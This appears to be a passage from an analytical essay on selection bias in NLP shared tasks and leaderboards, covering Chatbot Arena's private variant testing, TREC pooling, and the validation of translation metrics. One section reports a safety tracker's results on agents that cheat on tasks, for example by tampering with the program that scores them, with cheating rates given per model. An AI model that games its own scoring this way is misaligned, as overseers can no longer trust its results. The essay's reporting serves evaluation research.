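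Nissim and colleagues think organizers should be allowed to compete, especially in tasks that attract few teams. In their view, shared tasks exist mainly to advance research, and a fair contest matters less. Organizers may have the best system for a new problem, and everyone learns less if they keep it out. Nissim and colleagues would require both the overview paper and the system paper to disclose the organizers' involvement, so that readers can interpret the ranking for themselves. Not all of the papers in their sample disclosed it.

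Accepting organizers' entries with disclosure is reasonable if the question is what can be done, since a valid result shows that whoever produced it. Disclosure helps less with the ranking, because a reader who learns that the winner had early access to the data still can't tell how many points it was worth. In a table of four entries, the simplest precaution is to give the outside teams' ranks with and without the organizers' entry. The organizers can also freeze their system before they label the test set, and publish the code so that others can run it on new data.

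## Who enters, who stays away and who withdraws

Organizers can add baselines and stand-ins to a results table, but outside teams decide whether to enter, what to submit and whether to withdraw. The teams in the table may therefore differ systematically from other researchers working on the same problem.

Self-selection happens at four points. A group decides whether to register, and then whether to submit anything. If it submits, it may be able to choose which of its runs appear in the results. Finally, it decides whether to publish a description of its system.

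Many teams register for a shared task but never submit an entry, as happened in SemEval's 2025 narrative task. Registration and entry counts don't show what the missing teams would have scored, or whether they were weaker than the teams that entered.

### When entering is worth the trouble

A simple model helps to predict who stays away. Suppose a good result brings a team credit worth V, a bad one costs it L in reputation, and taking part requires work worth c. If the team puts its chance of a good result at q, entering is worthwhile when

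qV − (1 − q)L > c

which is the same as

q > (c + L) / (V + L)

If V = 10 and c = 3, a university group that would lose little from a low rank (L = 1) enters when its chance of a good result is above 36 percent. A company that sells a product for the same task might lose much more (L = 10) and would then need a chance above 65 percent. The companies that enter would therefore tend to finish higher than the university groups, even if companies in general were no better.

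A low rank can also benefit an entrant because, as Nissim and colleagues point out, taking part in a shared task usually leads to an accepted paper. If a bad result with a paper is worth 2 (L = −2), the threshold falls to 12.5 percent, and a student who needs a publication may enter with little hope of winning.

Costs can keep strong groups away too. A leading laboratory may have more profitable work for its engineers, which raises its cost of entering to, say, c = 8. With L = 1, it would enter only if it put its chance of success above 82 percent, so it would stay out even at 80 percent.

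The model also helps explain why so many teams register and then submit nothing. Registering takes little effort and often gets a team the data. Once the team has tried the data, it can judge its chances much better. The work it has already done is no longer a reason not to submit, but it may still stop if it scores poorly on the development data.

### How absences change the results

Suppose ten groups could enter a task, and their systems would score 46, 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 72. The groups that would score 50, 58, 64 and 72 use a new method, and the other six use an old one. The results depend on who turns up:

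| Who enters | Average score | Best score | New method's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60.0 | 72 | 1.7 |
| All but the four weakest | 65.3 | 72 | 4.0 |
| All but the four strongest | 55.0 | 62 | −1.5 |

If weak groups stay away, the task looks easier than it is and the new method's advantage appears to more than double. If strong groups stay away, the task looks harder than it is and the new method appears worse than the old one. Six groups enter in each case, so a reader can't tell from turnout alone which way the results are biased.

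Absences can raise or lower the average score, but they can't raise the best score, because removing systems never produces a higher maximum. Choosing among runs can. If a team's runs are equally good but their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will on average score about 2.3 points above their mean. A team that can pick its best test score has an advantage over an equally good team that submits once. Picking a run on development data is less of a problem, since luck on that data doesn't carry over to the test.

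The following table compares each gate's effect with an ideal in which every capable group submits one run, chosen in advance, and describes it:

| Gate | Average score | Best score | Mix of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | Higher or lower | Lower or unchanged | Fewer methods that take a lot of work to adapt |
| Submitting | Usually higher, but lower if strong teams pull out | Lower or unchanged | Fewer methods that did badly in development |
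| Choosing a run | Higher | Higher | More methods that suit the scoring rule |
| Publishing a description | Unchanged, unless organizers drop teams without papers | Unchanged, with the same exception | Fewer methods that failed or that teams want to keep secret |

### Why teams pull out

*Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) is mainly concerned with reputation. A team may withdraw for fear that a low rank will hurt its chances of funding, and a company may stay away because a low rank could hurt its product. Researchers also prefer to report what worked, so several institutions may try the same unsuccessful approach without knowing that others have tried it.

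One of their suggestions was to report only the upper half of the ranking. This would protect the weaker teams, but readers would lose considerable information, since the table for a task with four teams would have only two rows. In the example above, the average of the reported scores would be 66.4 instead of 60, even though all ten groups had entered.

Dušek and colleagues, who ran a shared task on generating text, let teams in the lower half withdraw their results or make them anonymous. Anonymity is much better for readers because it keeps a team's score in the table while protecting its name. It could also attract more entrants. In the model of entry, removing the reputational loss (L = 0) lowers the threshold to 30 percent for both the university group and the company.

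*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on why teams withdraw. It reports a 2017 survey that received 175 responses, 167 of them from people who knew what a shared task was. Five of these people had considered taking part in one but pulled out. Their reasons included a high barrier to entry, poor documentation and data that were hard to obtain, an unexpectedly heavy workload, a system that wasn't ready in time, and other commitments.

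None of the five people gave fear of a low rank as a reason. With so few answers, though, fear could still be behind as many as 45 percent of withdrawals (the one-sided 95 percent upper bound for zero cases in five). It is also an embarrassing reason to give, even in an anonymous survey.

The survey has a self-selection problem of its own. It recruited people through mailing lists and social media, and 133 of the 167 had taken part in a shared task, so it contains little about researchers who never enter. (The paper says that nine hadn't taken part and five had pulled out, which leaves 20 people unaccounted for. The nine is probably a misprint for 29.)

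Of the respondents asked, 81 percent agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage. This belief might keep small groups away by making them less optimistic about their chances, but agreeing with the statement doesn't show that a group stayed out. Only 29 percent felt strongly that success does or doesn't matter for funding, and they were evenly split, so the damage from a low rank probably varies a lot between teams.

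The survey also suggests that the runs and papers that appear are selective. Two thirds of respondents tended to tune their systems to the scoring rule rather than to real applications, and 40 percent said they always did. Seventy percent tended to report positive rather than negative results. If a team tried five methods and kept one, the overview paper may therefore show only that one success.

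### Companies and missing papers

In Nissim and colleagues' sample, company teams had a better average rank than teams without a company (about 0.22 against 0.52, where lower is better). Companies may have been better at the tasks, but they may also have stayed away when they expected to do badly.

If company teams were no better than anyone else, more than 200 of them would have had to correctly foresee a low rank and stay out for the rest to average 0.22. This assumes that the ranks of all company teams would have spread evenly from 0 (first) to 1 (last), and that every team heading for a rank worse than some cut-off stayed out. The cut-off would have to be about 0.44, so the 178 company teams in the sample would be what was left of about 400.

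Few companies could predict their rank that well, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Better resources probably explain much of it. But selection could explain some of companies' good record, and Nissim and colleagues couldn't measure how much because overview papers contain no evidence of the teams that withdrew.

About 9 percent of teams published no description of their system. The figure was about 10 percent for teams with no company involved and 4 percent for teams with one. This may be partly because company teams ranked higher, and a team with a good result has more reason to write about it.

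A published paper may leave out whatever made the system work, though. Some respondents to Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey said that teams from industry and government tended to be more guarded about what they reported. Others complained that the page limit, four pages in some tasks, left too little room for details.

Both weak and strong teams sometimes fail to describe their systems. Several respondents thought that only the best systems need a full description, so some low-ranked teams probably see little point in writing one. Other respondents complained about teams that did particularly well and then refused to publish their code or explain their method. Readers may therefore learn least about the methods at the top and bottom of the table, which they would most want to compare.

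### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Choosing among runs is hard to observe in a shared task, because teams usually keep the rejected runs on their own computers. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. It is well attended, but a small task would have the same problem if its teams could see their test scores before deciding what to publish.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A chatbot that scores 100 points higher than another is expected to win about 64 percent of their matchups.

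In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, then published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none.

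#### How much the choice is worth

As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The site's operators, who now call it Arena, replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise.

The operators are right that it was noise, but a company that picks the higher score benefits from noise. The size of the benefit depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one point on the scale changes the probability of winning by about 0.00144, and the share of wins in n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. Multiplying this by the expected maximum of several standard normal draws gives the average boost from publishing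 only the best of several identical models:

| Identical variants tested | Boost after 1,000 votes each | Boost after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In Arena's simulation, the boost was about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. They give about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

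*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical response, makes a more important objection, distinguishing between picking a lucky variant and picking one that really is better. The operators argue that helping a company find its best model is part of what a leaderboard is for.

The top-scoring variant usually leads partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky. Suppose the true quality of Meta's 27 variants had a standard deviation of 15 points, and each variant had received 1,000 votes. The best observed score would then be about 37 points above the average variant, with about 24 of those points due to real quality and 13 to luck. As new votes came in, the 13 points would gradually disappear and the 24 would remain.

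Those 24 points are a good reason to prefer the chosen model over Meta's other variants, but they don't show that Meta has better methods than a rival. If a rival tested only one variant, and its typical variant were 15 points better than Meta's typical one, Meta's chosen model would still be about 9 points ahead. A user could safely follow that ranking to pick the better chatbot, but a researcher who used it to judge which company trains better models would reach the wrong conclusion.

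#### Whether everyone could do it

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the system had capacity for. It adds that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. These accounts are compatible, since a policy can be open to everyone and still mainly help companies with many models to test.

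Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has entered its own language models in the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product.

The programmer Simon Willison thought that Arena's first reply avoided the main issue. The operators stressed that they publish scores only for models that companies release, but this still hides the scores of all the variants a company rejected. Even the model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public gets. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to please human voters. They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

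#### What the operators changed

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for any model whose maker had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. If the operators pool old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones would reduce the luck in a score to about a third of its original size.

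Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules. Any model that a company tested privately now has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the company tested. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. The new votes correct for luck in the private test, but a reader still can't tell whether a model was its maker's only attempt or the best of 27.

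### Putting bounds on the absent entries

Without knowing why groups stayed away, one can still calculate how much difference they could make. Suppose ten groups work on a problem, four of them enter a shared task, and three of the four beat the baseline. If none of the six absent groups could have beaten it, the share of the whole field that can is 3/10. If all six could have, it is 9/10. More generally, if k of n entrants succeed and the field has N groups, then

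k / N ≤ share of the field that can succeed ≤ (k + N − n) / N

The distance between the two limits is (N − n)/N, the proportion of the field that is absent, and more test questions can't narrow it.

Three of the four entrants beat the baseline, but concluding that 75 percent of the field can do so assumes that the absent groups are like the entrants. Even if the organizers had drawn the four at random from the field's ten groups, a standard 95 percent interval for the number able to beat the baseline would run from three to nine. If only three of the ten could beat it, a random four would include all three of them one time in 30, which is slightly too often for the interval to exclude that possibility.

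Averages have bounds as well. If the four entrants average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average for all ten groups could be anywhere from 28 to 88. The best score in the field could be anywhere from the best score in the table to 100.

The size of the field is often unknown, and the number of registrations is only a rough substitute. Even if all 66 entrants in the narrative task had beaten the baseline, as few as 21 percent of the 310 registered teams might have been able to do so.

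Groups that don't enter a shared task sometimes succeed where the entrants fail, as Ganescu and colleagues did with BabyLM's multimodal baselines in 2025.

#### Narrowing the range

A believable assumption can narrow the bounds. The upper limit falls from 90 to 75 percent if the six absent groups are no more likely to succeed than the four entrants, and the lower limit rises from 30 to 75 percent if they are at least as likely to succeed. Choosing between these assumptions requires some idea of why the groups stayed away. The reasons in Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey, such as workload and access to data, don't clearly support either assumption.

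It is better to test the absent groups' methods. If the organizers run the methods of four of the six absent groups and two of them beat the baseline, the range shrinks to between 5/10 and 7/10. The two failures are less informative than the two successes, because the organizers may have used those methods badly. If the failures are ignored, the upper limit returns to 9/10.

AI agents could make this kind of work less laborious by reimplementing methods from their published descriptions. *MLE-bench* already tests agents on Kaggle competitions, but building a system that scores well is different from reproducing someone else's method faithfully. Organizers could check an agent by asking it to rebuild a few of the systems that teams submitted and comparing the scores. If the rebuilt systems score much lower, the agent's failures with methods that no team submitted are weak evidence against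 those methods.

Nissim and colleagues propose a main track in which teams may use any code, data and models, provided they share them afterwards. This would let organizers run old entries on a new test even if the teams that built them don't return. Companies that can't share everything would enter a separate track, so the sharing rule needn't drive them away.

They also suggest a form for participants to report what didn't work. Organizers could send a shorter version to teams that register but never submit, asking what they tried, how well it worked on the development data and why they stopped. Some teams wouldn't answer, but organizers would no longer have to guess about those that gave reliable answers.

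Compulsory reporting of runs would show readers how many attempts lay behind a top score. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Such reporting would give no information about groups that never enter, and it might create more of them, because a team that must publish its failures has more to lose. If one of the four entrants in the example stayed away for this reason, the range would widen from 60 to 70 percentage points. Publishing rejected runs without the team's name would make teams less likely to stay away.

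### Tables in which the organizer runs every system

An organizer can avoid self-selection by teams by choosing the systems and running them itself. The security startup Gray Swan does this in a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. A developer can't withdraw a model because it did badly, or show only the best of 27 variants.

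This matters in AI safety because most safety data come from the developers themselves, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In Gray Swan's test of cheating, agents carry out ordinary tasks that they could appear to complete by taking a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A developer whose agent cheated in most runs would have had little reason to submit it.

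But selection remains, because Gray Swan now decides which models to test and on what. The tracker has reports on 78 models, but its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover only 54, and its cheating test only 20. The missing models may be older, or too expensive to run on a test with many long tasks.

Seven of the 20 models cheated less often than the best Google model, which cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Applied to all 78 models, the bounds for absent entries put the share of models below that rate anywhere from 9 to 83 percent. The results are therefore good evidence about the 20 models and their ranking, within the margin of error, but poor evidence about how common cheating is among AI models in general. Some of the margins are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

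Readers have to trust the organizer more than they would in a shared task. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the items are fair. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan is also building 12 more tests with Nvidia, which makes models that the tracker covers. The tracker shows no obvious sign of favouritism, since it lists a 94.3 percent rate of successful attacks on one of Nvidia's models. Gray Swan could add a stronger safeguard by announcing in advance which models it will run on each test, so that outsiders could notice if one were missing.

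## When the entries also help build the test

In most shared tasks, a missing team doesn't change the test, but some organizers build part of the test from the entries. In search tasks, the submitted runs determine which documents the assessors read. In machine translation, organizers use the submitted systems to check whether automatic scores agree with human judgement. Low turnout in such tasks can make the measurements less reliable, including those of systems built years later.

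### How pooling can mark a good system down

At TREC, each team lists its runs in the order it would like NIST to judge them. NIST takes the same number of runs from each team, collects the top documents from each run (traditionally 100 per topic) and removes the duplicates. An assessor reads this pool without knowing which run returned which document, and marks each document relevant or not. The scoring program treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant, although nobody has read it. Soboroff and Awad explain that this works if enough different runs contribute, because the pool should then contain the vast majority of the relevant documents.

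A small example shows how it can go wrong. Suppose the topic is car fires, and six documents are relevant, R1 to R6. Only R1, R2 and R3 contain the words "car" and "fire". Three runs look for those words, while a fourth also recognizes phrases such as "vehicle ablaze". The pool takes the top five documents from each run, and the score is precision, the share of a run's five documents that the assessor marked relevant:

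| Run | Top five documents | Precision if only runs 1–3 are in the pool | Precision if all four are in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1, R2, N1, R3, N2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | R2, R1, R3, N1, N3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | R1, R3, R2, N2, N4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | R1, R4, R5, R6, N5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The fourth run is the best of the four, but it comes last if it doesn't contribute to the pool. It would have come first if the assessors had read four more documents. The three similar runs filled 15 places with only seven different documents, so the second and third added little to the pool.

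The small pool also inflates the scores of the runs that built it. They appear to have found every relevant document because the assessor knows of only three, but they found only half. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that TREC's results overestimated recall (the share of relevant documents found) in this way, though the relative performance of the systems seemed reliable.

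Missing documents do less harm if they are missing at random, because every run then loses about equally. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees therefore considers bias much worse than incompleteness and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a larger one that may be biased.

In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a collection fair if it gives unbiased comparisons of the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it does so for other systems. The pool from runs 1 to 3 is fair but not reusable. Low turnout is therefore mainly a risk for later users of the data, because the original ranking can be sound even if the pool is poor.

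### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel tested reusability by treating each run as if it had never entered. He deleted the relevant documents that only that run had contributed to the pool, then compared the run's new score with its original one. According to Soboroff and Awad, a run's unique documents raised its score by an average of 0.5 percent in TREC-5, and by 3.5 percent at most. In TREC-3 the average was 2.2 percent. These percentages are relative to the score, so a 0.5 percent gain would take a run from 0.300 to about 0.302.

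Runs from the same team often find the same documents, so a stricter version of the test removes everything that only one team contributed. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists average differences of 0.8 percent for the main TREC-8 collection and 1.1 percent for the TREC-9 web collection. Researchers regard differences of that size as noise, since changing assessors can have as large an effect. Two cross-language collections had larger differences, of 6.3 and 8.0 percent.

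The test can fail in small tasks because it can't account for relevant documents that no entered run found. In the car fire example with all four runs in the pool, removing the fourth run's unique documents cuts its score from 0.8 to 0.2, a clear warning. But if only the first three runs enter, all three found every relevant document in the pool. The test then shows no change, even though the fourth run's score would be much too low if it were judged with that pool. Buckley and colleagues make the same point about pools built from very similar systems.

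Low turnout can also make the test too pessimistic about the real collection. With n teams, the test estimates how well a pool built by n − 1 teams would work for evaluating an outsider. Removing one team barely changes the pool when there are forty, but takes away a quarter of the contributors when there are four.

### Collections that turned out less reusable

#### A pool that was too shallow

Buckley and colleagues studied a collection of about a million news stories from TREC 2005. Fifty varied runs each contributed their top 55 documents per topic to the pool. NIST expected the pool to be good, but a run from the company Sabir Research contributed 405 relevant documents that no other run had found. Without those documents in the pool, the run's score would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

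TREC had used the same topics before, on an older collection. Sabir's system took 250 words per topic from the documents that assessors had judged relevant in that collection, so it depended much less on the words in the topic's title. Most search engines rank documents containing the title words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, and they can fill all 55 places, leaving no room for other kinds of relevant document. On average, a title word appeared in about 72 percent of the known relevant documents in the new collection, 59 percent of those in the older one, and 53 percent of the relevant documents that only Sabir's system found.

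The bias was discovered only because Sabir entered. Buckley and colleagues suspect that two collections of 25 million web pages, from 2004 and 2005, have the same problem. Their evidence is only circumstantial, because most runs searched for title words and none was different enough from the others to expose the bias.

The bias can only lower an outsider's score, because the error is always that a relevant document is counted as irrelevant. Buckley and colleagues therefore accept claims that a new method beats the published TREC results on these collections. But a new method that loses may have been marked down unfairly, as the fourth run was in the car fire example.

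#### Common Core 2017

The track described in *TREC 2017 Common Core Track Overview* (Allan, Harman and colleagues, 2017) aimed to attract diverse runs and avoid the pitfalls of pooling to a fixed depth. Fourteen groups took part. The track used a bandit method, which keeps drawing documents from whichever runs have been producing relevant ones.

In *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*, Voorhees (2018) judged the resulting collection less reusable than hoped. The assessors made 30,030 judgments on a collection of 1.8 million articles, and a large percentage of the relevant documents they found came from only one team. For 21 of the 50 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, which usually means many others remain undiscovered.

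Choosing which documents to judge by how likely they are to be relevant can be unfair to the entrants. On one topic, a single run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100 and supplied a third of the relevant documents that the bandit method selected. In a test with a small judging budget, the bandit method moved one run down 11 places on precision over the top ten documents. A method based on random sampling moved no run down more than one place on that measure, though it did worse than the bandit method on another measure.

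#### Cross-language search at TREC-8

In the TREC-8 cross-language track, systems searched documents in English, French, German and Italian. Braschler, Peters and Schäuble report in *Cross-Language Information Retrieval (CLIR) Track Overview* that twelve groups took part and eight attempted the main task. Those eight submitted 27 runs, 21 of which used the English version of the topics. At least half of the twelve groups used the same translation software, Systran, in some experiments. The pool was therefore less varied than the number of groups suggests.

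It was also very uneven across languages. TREC's *Cross Language Track* explains that the organizers asked for an extra Italian-only run to strengthen the pool. They judged 18 runs, including every group's first choice and others that had retrieved relatively many German or Italian documents. The collection still showed the 6.3 percent difference on the leave-out-uniques test, and Buckley and colleagues blame low participation in some languages for problems of this kind.

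Braschler and colleagues used a participating group's analysis of the previous year's pool to estimate that the ranking of systems at TREC-7 would probably have changed little if individual runs had gone unjudged. They accepted that groups that hadn't taken part might find their own results harder to interpret, and hoped this would encourage those groups to enter next time. Their entries would improve the next pool but leave the existing one unchanged.

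### Teams, variety and depth

Large tasks usually have many teams, varied methods and plenty of judging, so it is hard to tell which of these makes a pool good. The main TREC-8 collection from 1999 drew 129 runs from 41 teams, and assessors judged the top 100 documents from 71 of those runs. Only 13 of the 129 runs were manual, meaning a person helped with the search, but manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents, or 24 percent. This suggests that a few teams with determined human searchers can add more to a pool than many teams running similar software.

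One advantage of a small task is that assessors can judge each run more deeply. The TREC-8 assessors read about 1,740 documents per topic. With four runs and no overlap between them, the same effort would cover the top 430 or so documents from each run instead of the top 100. In the 2005 news collection, by contrast, the many varied runs used up the judging budget at a depth of 55.

TREC-COVID, a set of search tasks on coronavirus research in 2020, shows that having many runs can partly make up for judging only a few documents from each. In the first round, assessors judged the top seven documents from one run by each of 56 teams. *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1* (Voorhees, 2020) extended the depth to 14 and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau stayed above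 0.95 on all four measures. But this collection had only about 50,000 documents, so the assessors had read about 1 percent of it for each topic, an unusually large share. One system's rank can also change a lot even when tau is high. In a similar comparison that used all judgments through the second round, tau was 0.945 on precision over the top five documents, yet one run moved 33 places.

In a small task, variety probably matters most. Organizers can pay assessors to read further, but reading further down three similar lists mostly turns up more documents of the same kind. In a very large collection, depth can be just as important, as the Sabir run showed. The number of teams matters least in itself, though recruiting more teams is often the easiest way to get variety. Organizers can also add variety themselves, as the NTCIR organizers did when they included their own manual runs in the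 pools for their first collections.

### Old collections and neural search engines

Neural search engines match meanings as well as words, so they might be at a disadvantage on old collections in the same way as the fourth run in the car fire example. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes that most test collections predate these engines, and that even the pools for some newer collections included no neural runs trained on large labelled datasets.

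In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested the main TREC-8 collection by running three neural systems and two BM25 baselines on it. They pooled the top 50 documents from these systems with those from 52 old runs that had never contributed to the original judging pool. New assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant, or about 4 percent.

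Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the new ones added. Tau was 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for precision over the top ten documents. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, so a tau of 0.993 means that only about 30 changed order.

However, the neural runs weren't especially strong. Voorhees and colleagues hadn't adapted them to this collection, and two of the three ranked below plain BM25. A better neural system might find more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think such a system is unlikely to be badly misjudged, because that would require it to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones.

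They also checked whether neural runs could have replaced the human searchers in 1999. After removing the 1,131 documents that only manual runs had found, they built new pools from the neural runs, the baselines and the leftover automatic runs. These pools recovered fewer than 100 of those documents, so modern software doesn't automatically provide the variety that manual searchers did.

The study is reassuring about a collection with 41 teams, deep pools and a large budget, but it provides little evidence about collections built from a handful of runs or from shallow pools. TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, for example, had shallow pools. It included neural runs, but assessors initially judged only the top ten documents from each run.

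### Validating a metric on a few systems

In machine translation, people rate some translations by hand, but researchers need automatic metrics for everyday use. BLEU, a long-established metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. To test a metric, WMT's organizers score the submitted translation systems with it and compare the results with human ratings. Each system is one data point in that comparison, so thousands of extra sentences can't make up for having only three or four systems.

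Two unrelated rankings of three systems have a 1 in 6 chance of agreeing perfectly, because three systems can be ordered in six ways. With four systems the chance is 1 in 24. If organizers test ten unrelated metrics on four systems, the chance that at least one ranks them perfectly by luck is about 35 percent. Real metrics resemble one another, which lowers this figure, but picking the best metric after seeing the results is still risky.

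Correlations between metric and human scores are also uncertain when few systems take part. A correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95 percent interval of −0.45 to almost 1 with four systems, and 0.62 to 0.98 with ten.

#### When one bad system makes a metric look good

Suppose people give four systems scores of 72, 71, 70 and 40, and a metric gives the same systems 30, 31, 32 and 10. The metric ranks the three good systems in reverse order, but its correlation with the human scores is 0.99 because it also scores the fourth system far below the rest. Without that system, the correlation is −1.

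Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in WMT's 2019 results. They identified outliers from the human scores, using each system's distance from the median, and recalculated the correlations without them. For English to German, two of the 22 systems were outliers:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
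| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text rather than a reference translation, had looked excellent, but its scores didn't separate the other 20 systems at all. An outlier can also make a metric look worse. Removing one from the Gujarati-to-English systems raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle whether metrics do worse on strong systems. Earlier results had suggested that metrics fail on the best systems, because correlations with human scores often fell sharply when researchers looked only at the top four. Mathur and colleagues tried other groups of four. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the systems ranked first to fourth but perfect for those ranked second to fifth. These groups share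 three systems, so a change that large is probably mostly noise.

Removing outliers from a small task can also leave too few systems to validate a metric. In the example above, only three would remain. Mathur and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs of systems across all language pairs. Published papers typically report gains of one or two BLEU points, but human raters confirmed a difference of that size as a real improvement only about half the time.

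#### What WMT does now

WMT has since moved towards comparing pairs of systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. In the example with four systems, the metric gets three of the six pairs right and scores 50 percent, no better than chance. This is a much more sensible assessment of the metric than a correlation of 0.99.

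According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), WMT officially ranked metrics at the level of whole systems in 2024 by soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how statistically clear each difference between systems is. So a metric loses little for reversing two systems that people could barely tell apart. Metrics are now usually compared with experts' detailed counts of translation errors.

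The samples of systems have also grown. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses datasets with 12 to 15 systems per language pair for 2023 and 21 to 26 for 2024. With n systems, each one appears in 2/n of the system pairs, which is half of them when there are four systems but only 8 percent when there are 26. A single odd system therefore has much less influence now.

A system can be odd because its builders used a metric to produce its translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes a WMT24 entry, Tower-v2-MBR, that used the metric COMET to choose among candidate translations. It ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour such systems, and that the human evaluation would replace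 it. If one of only four entries were built this way, half of the pairwise comparisons would involve it.

### Generated answers and automatic judges

Many search tasks now ask for a written answer instead of a list of documents. At TREC, assessors write a list of facts or questions that a good answer should cover. They then check whether the cited documents support the sentences in each submitted answer, and match the supported sentences to the list.

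This makes the results much harder to reuse. If a new search engine returns a document that an assessor judged in 1999, the old judgment still applies. But a new system that writes answers will usually produce a new one, and somebody has to read it. Soboroff and Awad therefore say that current methods are labour-intensive and don't create reusable test collections. An outside team can't score its system a year later using the old judgments alone, so a thinly attended task is likely to remain a comparison of the few systems that entered.

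A reliable automatic judge would solve much of this problem. In TREC Auto-Judge, a track for testing such judges, participants receive all the runs from another track, predict each system's score and produce a leaderboard. The pilot began in late 2025 with answers from four TREC tracks. The organizers didn't want to wait, because four such tracks rarely run at once and commercial language models might later train on the test data. The 2026 edition uses two tracks, and submissions were due on 14 October. The organizers will check the entries against human assessments, which become available after the TREC 2026 conference.

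The pilot's main measure was Kendall's tau between the predicted leaderboard and the official one, so this check also depends on turnout. With four systems, a judge ranking them at random would reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in 6. With seven systems, the number of groups in TREC's 2025 video question answering track, the chance falls to about 1 in 66. A given number of runs would help less if they came from a few groups than if each came from a different group.

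Even a judge that reproduces the official ranking well has been shown to work only on the kinds of answers that teams submitted. If those teams all used similar language models, the judge might misjudge a later system that writes very differently. Organizers could check for this by developing the judge without one team's answers, then testing it on those answers. As with leave-out-uniques, organizers will learn little from this check if all the teams' systems are alike.

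## Small competitions in interpretability and AI safety

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. AI safety researchers want such explanations because a network can pass every available test and still have a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. Competitions in this field are recent and small, and some organizers also compete.

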